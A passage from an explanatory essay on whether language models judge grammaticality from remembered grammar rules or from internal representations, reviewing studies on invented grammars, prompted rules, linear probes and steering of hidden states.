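These models are long out of date, but the task is still relevant because most grammar rules are useless to someone who can't find the parts of a sentence. For example, "The verb agrees with its subject" helps only if one knows which noun is the subject. GPT-4 was much better at finding these parts in the familiar word order, so it had probably learned to do so largely from ordinary English sentences. Even if a model remembers the agreement rule from a grammar book, its answer also depends on an analysis of the sentence that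 the book did not supply.

A judgement version of the experiment would be a better test of the earlier-requests account. Researchers could tell a model that verbs come last in the altered English and ask it to judge "Tim Lucas saw" and "Tim saw Lucas". Remembered verdicts and ordinary grammar rules favour "Tim saw Lucas", while the stated rule favours "Tim Lucas saw". They would also have to measure the probabilities of both strings after the instructions, because if the instructions had made "Tim Lucas saw" more probable, a correct answer could come from the model's own probabilities.

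*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) has models translate and write stories in made-up languages with stated rules. One language has no pronouns, while another uses "vf" for "he" and "px" for "she". These tasks require a model to produce the language. Asking it to judge sentences in the same languages would let researchers compare what it writes with what it accepts.

### Grammars nobody has seen before

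Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, went further and invented whole grammars at random. Here is a tiny grammar in the same format:

- S → A B
- A → A A
- A → t1
- B → t2

A string is in the language if applying the rules to S can produce it. For example, "t1 t1 t2" is in the language, because S becomes A B, the A becomes A A, and each letter then becomes a symbol, but "t2 t1" is not. Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of the S → A B kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The prompt contained the grammar and one string, and the model had to end its reply with "Yes" or "No". With so many possible combinations, there is practically no chance that a model had seen the same question in training.

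They tested eight models in April and May 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out hidden reasoning before they reply. Most did well with small grammars and short strings, so they understood the task. All of them fell to nearly 50% on the larger grammars, even though the ungrammatical strings were random sequences of symbols, which should be easier to reject than a correct string with a single error.

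The task is difficult partly because of the amount of work involved. Standard methods for checking a string take time proportional to G × ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as much work. A model would have to write more reasoning as the problems got harder, but the models wrote less and switched from working through the rules to guessing from superficial features.

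A grammar that covered English even approximately would need orders of magnitude more rules than these. Yet GPT-4o is nearly perfect on many of BLiMP's sets while replying with a single letter. It is very unlikely to do this by working through a remembered grammar in the way this task requires. The usage rules that people write down are much shorter because they leave most of the analysis to the reader. So I think the earlier-requests account is implausible in the version where remembered rules alone produce the verdict. Remembered rules could still decide the verdict once the network has analysed the sentence by other means.

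### What models can say about grammar

If models rely on remembered rules, they should presumably be able to answer questions about grammar. Arčon and colleagues tested this with the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database in which linguists have recorded 192 features across 2,660 languages. They turned each feature into a multiple-choice question, for example about how a language expresses "hand" and "arm" or where it puts negative words.

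GPT-4o answered correctly 36.7% of the time, averaged over the features. Random choice would score 23.4%, and always choosing the most common answer for each feature would score 53.9%. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than GPT-4o. The average is low mostly because of languages with little presence online. In a sample of 100 better-documented languages, GPT-4o scored 69.8% for English and 25.4% for Maricopa, a language of the American Southwest.

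Arčon and colleagues note that the database is public and may have been in the training text, but they think the low scores make direct recall unlikely to matter much. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language was the best predictor of how well models answered questions about it. They suggest that languages with more articles also have more text describing their grammar. But these languages have more ordinary text too, and their survey of earlier work mentions that string probabilities favour the right sentence more often in languages with more text. String probabilities don't require knowledge of grammar books, so the link with Wikipedia articles doesn't show which kind of text matters.

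Another of their comparisons comes closer to measuring how much people discuss grammar. They counted search results for the names of the features and compared the counts with accuracy across nine areas of grammar. The correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Gemma, but only 0.05 for Llama. Each correlation is based on only nine data points, so I would not draw strong conclusions from any of them.

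Models can also judge sentences better than they can describe the language. Gemma-3-27B answered only 39.2% of the database questions about English correctly. Chen and Jumelet found that it chose the right sentence in 74.0% of pairs across 101 languages. The two scores are not directly comparable, since guessing gives 50% on pairs and much less on the database questions. Many of those questions also concern facts that nobody needs in order to judge a sentence, such as whether English has an average number of consonants. It would be fairer to ask the model for the rule that each sentence pair tests.

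Other tests require models to find grammatical rules for themselves. Arčon and colleagues describe two based on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Even strong models of 2025 struggled with these. In another test, models had to fill in missing words in 18 languages that have little text online. They did only slightly better than chance without a description of the grammar, and improved when given one. Models can therefore use explicit grammatical information they are given, at least to some extent. These tests don't show whether models use such information from memory when they judge an English sentence.

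### Reasoning before the answer

So far, most of the answers in this debate have been a single word, letter or number. When a model writes out its reasoning first, every word it writes becomes new input for the network. It could write the sentence as it would normally say it and compare the two versions, so its own probabilities could affect the answer in a way that a one-word reply doesn't allow. It could also write down a rule from a grammar book and apply it. Better answers after reasoning are therefore compatible with both accounts, and telling them apart requires looking at what the reasoning contains.

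Scheinberg and colleagues began by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet reason about the popsicle pair. Sonnet first paraphrased both sentences. It turned the ungrammatical one into "A popsicle freezes only if Danielle, and no one else, admires it", which is good English and no longer has the problem with "ever". Sonnet then concluded that both sentences were grammatical and chose the wrong one as clearer. Scheinberg and colleagues say that models often begin with a paraphrase and lose the relevant detail this way. This resembles the silent repair that may explain why people accept the Russia sentence.

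They then compared several kinds of help on the 20 difficult BLiMP sets: an instruction to reason step by step, a short explanation of the relevant rule, and three labelled pairs of the same type. OpenAI's o1 had written the explanations for a beginner, without example sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | No help | Reasoning | Stated rule | Rule and reasoning | Three labelled pairs |
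|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 72.5 | 78.4 | 65.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 61.2 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 80.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 |

Reasoning alone helped GPT-4o and Haiku, made almost no difference to Sonnet and lowered GPT-3.5's score. Its effect also depended on the construction. GPT-4o improved from 72.7% to 90.0% on sentences with words like "himself", but stayed at 77% on restrictions on forming questions. Wu and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 2023, when step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's score on ordinary word order from 88% to 76% but slightly raised it on most of the altered orders. All these models are old, and current ones have had far more training in reasoning, so these effect sizes probably no longer hold.

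### A rule in the prompt

The stated rule improved every model's average, and the improvement depended on the rule's content. When Scheinberg and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o an explanation of an unrelated construction, it scored 75.8%, slightly below its score with no help.

A bad explanation can also mislead a model. On sentences that leave out a repeated noun, Sonnet scored 81.0% without help, 98.0% when it reasoned with o1's explanation, and only 62.0% when it reasoned with one it had written itself. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with 92.0% and 59.3%. The models evidently based their answers on the explanation.

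The clearest reversal came from Chinese, where *haishi* ("or") in a question that offers alternatives cannot occur with *ma*, a particle that turns a statement into a yes/no question. GPT-3.5 chose the correct sentence in only 18.7% of the pairs testing this rule, so it strongly favoured the wrong one. Written reasoning did not help (16.7%), but stating the rule in the prompt raised the score to 99.3%. A stated rule can therefore override whatever normally determines the ranking, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had not been applying this rule before.

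Scheinberg and colleagues conclude that models have learned many rules but fail to apply them. Sonnet's improvement from 79.8% to 90.3% when given its own explanations fits this conclusion. However, the request for an explanation included sample pairs with the good and bad sentences labelled. Sonnet could have inferred the rule from those labels, or at least used them to choose among candidate rules. Removing the labels would show how much of the rule it had already learned.

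In another condition, Scheinberg and colleagues put all their BLiMP explanations into the prompt together and left the model to find the one it needed. GPT-4o scored 77.8%, no better than with no explanation. If it couldn't pick out the right rule from the explanations in its prompt, it seems doubtful that it regularly picked out the right one from everything it had read in training. The comparison is imperfect, because recalling something from training is a different process from searching a prompt, and newer models handle long prompts better.

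The success of the labelled pairs suggests that the models judge by analogy. Three examples helped the two larger models more than a rule with reasoning did. This is less surprising in BLiMP than elsewhere, because all the pairs in a set share a template and the new pair differs from the examples mostly in its vocabulary. Still, three labelled pairs in the prompt raised Sonnet's accuracy from about 80% to 97%, so the many labelled sentences in its training text might also have a considerable effect. This is a guess, since a model can use an example in the prompt much more easily than one from training.

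### Training without talk about grammar

Training a model without this material would test whether models need it, but none of the experiments described so far did this. Researchers would remove grammar books, linguistics papers, language lessons, forum questions about usage and every published test set from a large training corpus, then train a model on what remained. They would train a second model of the same size on the same corpus with an equal amount of other text removed, so that any difference between the models would not be due just to having less training text.

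Both models would then need a little practice in the answer format. That practice would include labelled sentences, and the results with three labelled pairs show that a model can learn a lot from very few. So if the practice covered agreement errors, the test would have to cover something quite different, such as the placement of "ever".

If the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on these new kinds of error, models would not need remembered rules or verdicts to judge sentences, though an ordinary model might still use the ones it has. If the filtered model did much worse, the earlier-requests account would gain strong support, but only if both models still gave the grammatical sentences higher probabilities equally often. This condition matters because some rare constructions may occur mainly in linguistics papers, and removing those papers could damage the model's ability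 to use the construction as well as its knowledge about it.

The filtering would be difficult, because a search for "ungrammatical" would find a syntax paper but not a comment that says "fewer, not less" under a stranger's post. The models would also have to be fairly large. Hu and Frank found that some small models answered close to chance even with ordinary training, so filtering could not make their answers noticeably worse.

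A cheaper experiment would add training text instead of removing it. Researchers could train an existing model further on invented usage guides that condemn a normal construction, check that the model still found the construction as probable as before in ordinary text, and ask it about new sentences that contain the construction. If the model now rejected those sentences, that would show that a model can learn verdicts from usage guides, but not how many of its existing verdicts it learned that way.

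## A mark of ill-formedness in the hidden states

Even a model trained without any text about grammar would need some basis for its verdicts. On the sentence-representation account, that basis is a mark in the hidden states that the network produces while processing an ungrammatical sentence. Two 2026 studies looked for such a mark in base models, and both found a signal that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and is not just string probability in another form. It is much harder to test whether a model uses this signal when someone asks it whether a sentence is grammatical.

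### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. They run many labelled sentences through the model and record the hidden state at one position, often the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the sentence as grammatical if the total is above a cut-off. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the total measures how far along that direction the sentence's hidden state lies. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

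The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. If μ¹ is the average hidden state of the grammatical sentences and μ⁰ that of the ungrammatical ones, then

θ = μ¹ − μ⁰ and g(x) = σ(θ·x).

Here x is the hidden state of a new sentence minus the overall average, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe classifies the sentence as grammatical if g(x) is above 0.5, which happens when θ·x is positive.

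Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Two grammatical sentences have the states (5, 3) and (7, 5), and two ungrammatical ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The group averages are (6, 4) and (2, 2), so θ is (4, 2), and the overall average is (4, 3). A new sentence has the state (5, 2), and subtracting the overall average gives (1, −1). Its score is 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, so g is 0.88 and the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical.

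A direction found this way can mix several properties. If the first number tracked well-formedness and the second tracked probability, θ would depend on both, because the grammatical sentences in this small sample also happened to be more probable. An ungrammatical but very common sentence at (−1, 3), again after subtracting the average, would score −4 + 6 = 2 and pass. Researchers can correct for this by finding the direction φ of the unwanted property and subtracting the part of θ that lies along it:

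θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ.

With φ = (0, 1), the corrected direction is (4, 0), and the common sentence scores −4.

Wang and colleagues used a logistic probe, which adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its errors. Such a probe is usually more accurate than one based on the difference of averages, but with thousands of adjustable weights it can find distinctions that are very faint in the hidden states. Li and Kim therefore used the difference of averages in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. Their accuracies are lower, but their probe can only succeed if the distinction is fairly prominent.

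### Training on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books and made a damaged copy of each one they could. They inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five, or shuffled five neighbouring tokens. For example, deleting two words turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". This gave them a large training set without labels from linguists.

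Damage of this kind doesn't always make a sentence ungrammatical, so Claude Opus 4.6 judged a sample of 5,000 originals and 5,000 damaged sentences as a check. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged ones. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if Claude had chosen the better sentence in each pair, which is easier than judging each sentence alone. The check also relies on a language model's answers about acceptability, and the source of such answers is what is in dispute.

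A more convincing test of the probe uses real errors, which seldom look like random damage. The table compares the probe with average log probability per token on BLiMP and two other English test sets. CoLA contains 10,657 single sentences, 70.4% of them acceptable. Each range covers the 95% confidence intervals for all six models.

| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs right | 75–80% | 80–88% |
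| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's largest improvement over string probability is on single sentences, where probability is weakest. On agreement between words like "that" and their nouns, the probe's AUC was 0.81 to 0.97, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for probability. Probability was more accurate on pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words, at 82% to 89% compared with 71% to 78% for the probe.

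Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the specific errors in BLiMP and tested them on the randomly damaged sentences. The AUC was at least 0.97, so the network represents the two kinds of ill-formedness in largely similar ways.

The result was reversed for plausibility. String probability was much better than the probe at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the award" over "The actor won the battle". If the probe had mainly measured how expected a sentence was, it should have done well here too.

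The probe's scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with string probability. The rank correlation, which compares the order in which two measures place the sentences, was 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym. Giving the probe the sentence's log probability as an extra input did not consistently improve it. Wang and colleagues showed separately that the hidden states already contain a rough estimate of the log probability, which could explain this result.

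### How the answers compare with the probe

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also asked the same six models whether sentences were acceptable. They included a few labelled examples in the prompt and counted the answer as "Yes" if "Yes" was more probable than "No". The probe was more accurate than the answers for every model on every test set. On BLiMP, the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, answered with close to chance accuracy.

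These models' hidden states therefore contain information about grammar that is not fully reflected in their answers, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The probe learned its cut-off from tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while the prompt supplied only a few examples. The scoring also penalises a bias towards "Yes" or "No", so some errors may come from the cut-off rather than a failure to tell the sentences apart. These are also base models, which often handle questions badly.

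Comparing results sentence by sentence would be more informative than comparing total accuracy. Researchers could collect the sentences on which the probe and the string probability disagree, and check which of the two the model's answers tend to match. This would not require changing the network.

The results for different kinds of error give a hint of an answer. Ide and colleagues found that yes/no answers did better than their probability template on subject–verb agreement for most models, and worse on ellipsis and quantifiers. The probe shows part of the same pattern when compared with plain string probability. In all six models, it was at least as accurate on subject–verb agreement and less accurate on ellipsis. But on quantifiers it was at least as accurate in five of the six, which doesn't fit the pattern. The two studies also used different models, so the partial match is little more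 than a reason to run the sentence-by-sentence comparison.

### The word where the sentence goes wrong

Li and Kim tested 25 models, from the 14-million-parameter Pythia to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, and used only the last hidden layer. They fitted a probe to 1,600 sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets. A probe succeeded on a set if it was more accurate than one fitted to shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points.

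The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the sets in the smallest Pythia to 94.0% in the largest Qwen3 and generally rose with model size. Every model except the smallest succeeded on at least 27 sets. A probe can succeed on a set with only 56% accuracy. In a later experiment, accuracy in English averaged about 67% in the five models with the strongest signals.

When Li and Kim used the probe to choose between the sentences in a pair, it was up to 13 points less accurate than string probability in small models and up to 7 points more accurate in large ones. So the signal seems to become clearer in larger models, at least relative to their output probabilities.

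For 40 of the BLiMP sets, Li and Kim knew which word made the sentence ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". They fitted separate probes to the hidden states just before that word, at the word itself, and at the final punctuation mark. No model showed a signal before the word, but every model showed one at the word and at the end. The lack of an earlier signal suggests that the probes weren't relying on some accidental difference in how the sentences began.

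A probe fitted to one kind of error usually worked on others as well. Li and Kim tried all 1,600 combinations of fitting set and test set in each model. Excluding combinations in which both sets had the same kind of error lowered the success rate by only about four points at the critical word and two at the end of the sentence. Accuracy depended on the kind of error, more at the critical word than at the end of the sentence. This would fit a network that first represents a particular mistake and then carries forward a more general sign of error, although the probe results don't establish that one leads to the other.

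### Probability against grammar

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than their ungrammatical partners, so a probe might learn to detect probability instead of grammar. Li and Kim tested this by fitting the probe to ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth of the available sentences and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A probe that detected only probability would learn the wrong direction from these sentences and do no better than chance on new ones.

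Accuracy hardly changed. It fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose, by up to 6.12 points. Choosing sentences so that probability and grammar agreed also made little difference.

This is good evidence that the probe does not measure the probability of the whole string. But it leaves open a version of the own-distribution account in which the network records how much less probable each word is than its nearest alternative. Li and Kim's misleading data resemble a collection of sentences like "The price of the tickets have gone up again", which is fairly probable despite its error, and "The yak near the turnips has outgrown its cardigan", which is improbable throughout but contains no error. In the tickets sentence, "have" is much less probable than "has", while no word in the yak sentence is improbable compared with its nearest alternative. A probe that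 detected such differences could therefore pass the test without detecting grammaticality as such.

The timing doesn't show whether the probe detects ill-formedness or surprise, because a wrong word is also surprising at the point where it appears. The weak correlations with string probability don't show this either, since total surprisal depends mostly on the message. The plausibility result is harder to explain if the probe detects surprise, as "battle" should be more surprising than "award". But many different nouns could follow a verb, so an odd noun's surprisal may exceed the expected level by less than a wrong verb form's does.

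### Where the network records surprise

The obvious comparison for a grammaticality probe is the record of surprise that G. and Lindsey found in Llama-3.1-70B. This record tracks the surprisal of the token the network has just received, so a probe at the final punctuation mark could detect an earlier error only if the network had carried information about it forward. G. and Lindsey also found that the hidden states encode running averages of the model's uncertainty over several tokens, so the network keeps some information about its earlier predictions.

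The location of the record varies. The directions that tracked surprise in a base model reading web text were almost perpendicular to those in the instruction-tuned model reading its own replies. The directions were also nearly perpendicular when G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format the same and changed only whether the model read its own replies or another model's. A researcher who located the record in ordinary text could therefore miss the one relevant when a user asks about a sentence.

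Researchers could find a surprise direction and a grammaticality direction in the same model, on the same kind of text, and subtract the first from the second with the formula for θ′. Li and Kim have already done this with directions from 26 sets of sentences that differ in other properties, including truth, plausibility and how easily a reader can picture what a sentence describes. The grammaticality probes worked about as well afterwards. As a check on the method, they also subtracted directions from other grammaticality probes, and accuracy fell to about chance. They did not subtract a direction for surprisal. If a grammaticality probe still worked after that, the case for a separate mark would be much stronger.

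### Implausible sentences and other languages

Li and Kim also tested how much implausibility interferes with the signal. They fitted probes to plausible sentences and applied them to implausible ones with the same structure, in which the verbs had unsuitable subjects or objects. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average and by at most 4.3 points in any model. A probe that detected only oddness should have done much worse, because all the new sentences were odd, whether grammatical or not.

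Grammaticality probes succeeded on 55.9% of tests on other grammatical errors and 11.2% of tests of properties such as plausibility and truth. Li and Kim conclude that the direction they found in the hidden states mixes grammaticality with a weaker signal of general acceptability.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the probe trained on damaged English also worked to some extent in other languages. The clearest results came from Gemma-2-9B, where the probe's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for string probability. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's AUC was higher than string probability's by 0.15 in Russian, by at most 0.06 in the other languages, and not at all in Japanese. But string probability was better at choosing between the two sentences of Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested.

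Probes trained on other languages transferred poorly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60 in Llama-3.2-1B. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's representations. But they trained these probes on existing collections of labelled sentences rather than on 50,000 damaged ones, which may explain part of the result.

Li and Kim fitted probes to English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In two Llama models, the English probes succeeded nearly as often as probes fitted to the language being tested. In an OLMo model and Qwen3-4B, their success rate fell sharply. A mark of ill-formedness that covers several languages therefore seems possible, but not all capable models have one that a single direction can capture.

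### Information that a model does not use

A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract information from the hidden states, but not that later parts of the network depend on it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats these as separate conditions. Establishing the second requires an experiment in which altering the information changes what the model does.

In Llama-3.1-70B, G. and Lindsey could read the entropy of the model's next prediction from its hidden states about as clearly as the surprise of the last token. Pushing the hidden states along the surprise direction changed that entropy. Pushing them along the entropy direction for the model's own replies had almost no effect on it, even though that direction seems to describe entropy.

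*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) reports a similar contrast. The paper's steering vectors contained information about how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing this information changed which structures the model preferred. The vectors also contained error signals that could have helped the model adapt to earlier examples, but the model did not use them when producing text.

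A mark of ill-formedness in the hidden states might affect the network's answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?", or it might help the network predict the next words without affecting its answers to questions.

### Removing or strengthening the mark

To find out, researchers would have to change the mark while a model answers the question. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which applies such edits to a direction that separates languages, gives the two basic operations. Let h be a hidden state, μ the average state, and d the direction scaled to a length of one. Removing the information means

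h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d,

and strengthening it means

h′ = h + αΔd,

where Δ is the typical distance between the two groups along the direction and α sets the strength of the push.

In the two-number example, the sentence at (5, 2) had a score of 2. Removing its component along θ moves it to (4.6, 1.8), where the score is 0 and the probe no longer assigns it to either group. Moving it twice as far, to (4.2, 1.6), gives a score of −2, so the probe classifies it as ungrammatical.

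For a real model, researchers would make such a change at the tokens of the sentence inside the question and measure the log odds of "Yes" against "No". If the answer depends on the mark, shifting the hidden states towards the ungrammatical side should make "No" more likely even when the sentence is grammatical. Removing the mark should bring the log odds for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences closer together.

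The experiment would need several controls. Pushing the same distance in a random direction would show how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the network. Asking an unrelated question, such as whether the sentence mentions an animal, would show whether the push favours "No" in general. The researchers would also have to check that the push left the record of surprise unchanged, because if it changed, the result would fit the own-distribution account equally well.

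If removing one direction at one layer did not change the model's answer, the result would be hard to interpret, because later layers might still use the same information stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that a probe could work with only about ten numbers taken from across the layers, and that even randomly chosen numbers carried some of the signal.

### The closest experiments so far

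No published study appears to have edited a grammaticality direction and recorded the model's yes/no answers. Researchers have carried out several parts of this experiment separately.

Researchers have edited syntax inside a network before. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered the encoding of relative clauses in BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, and measured how its word predictions changed. They did not ask the model for judgements.

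*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) reports a search for internal detectors of grammatical errors in six models, including GPT-2 and Qwen3.5. Hardy and Padó used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. They chose the features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences and set them to zero. If these features marked ill-formedness, removing them should have made ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

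The removal made ungrammatical sentences more probable for many kinds of error, but it usually affected grammatical sentences too. Only GPT-2 met all of Hardy and Padó's criteria with statistical significance, and only for one of 13 kinds of error. They conclude that either the models lack clearly separate error detectors or the method failed to find them.

One of Hardy and Padó's criteria is meant to test whether removing the features affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The formula is stricter, because it requires the ungrammatical sentences to be more probable than the grammatical ones after the removal, which depends heavily on how the two compared before. In GPT-2, removing the features for agreement between determiners and nouns raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by only 0.05, but still failed the criterion. In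 the published GPT-2 figures, the removal shifted the balance towards the ungrammatical sentence for 12 of the 13 kinds of error, though often very slightly and in the most favourable layer. The features seem more likely to reflect a mixture of ill-formedness and general fluency than neither. Since Hardy and Padó measured only sentence probabilities, their results are little evidence about how models answer questions about grammaticality.

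*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) measured yes/no judgements. Six models, with up to 70 billion parameters, received ten labelled examples and then judged a new sentence. Some sets of examples followed ordinary grammar, so that "a woman reads a chapter" was correct and "a woman reads chapter a" was incorrect. Others followed invented rules based on counting, such as one that puts "doesn't" in a fixed position and makes "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" correct.

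For each neuron (one number in the output of a layer's components), the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if that neuron took the value it had for the matching sentence with the opposite label. They then replaced the values of the most influential 1% of neurons with averages. This lowered accuracy on ordinary grammar more than replacing the same number of random neurons, or neurons that mattered for the counting rules.

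The answers to these questions therefore depend on particular parts of the network, and those parts differ between ordinary grammar and counting rules. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues selected neurons for their effect on the answer, not for what they encode. So some may carry a mark of ill-formedness, while others represent word order, record surprise or compare the new sentence with the labelled examples.

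In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the full experiment on a related kind of judgement. They studied general statements such as "Lions have manes", which people accept, and "Lions are male", which people reject although it is true of more lions. All these sentences are grammatical, so the question is whether they are acceptable as claims about a whole kind.

Abassy and colleagues found directions in six models for properties that might affect the rating, such as whether the statement is factually accurate or claims too much. They added each direction to the hidden state at the end of the question, before the instruction about the answer format, so that the state could not already contain the number the model would give. On a scale from −3 to 3, adding a standard amount of the accuracy direction raised the expected rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points, depending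 on the model. Adding the same amount of a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. Adding the direction for claiming too much lowered the rating in every model, so the effect was not just a tendency towards higher numbers.

They also made smaller, more realistic changes by moving one sentence to another's position along a direction. For accuracy, this still moved the rating by up to 1.8 points in five of the six models. For how striking a property is, as in "Mosquitoes carry malaria", a standard push had raised the ratings by between 0.22 and 0.51 points, but the realistic change moved them by no more than 0.07. An experiment on grammar that used only large pushes could similarly find an effect that plays almost no part in the model's ordinary answers.
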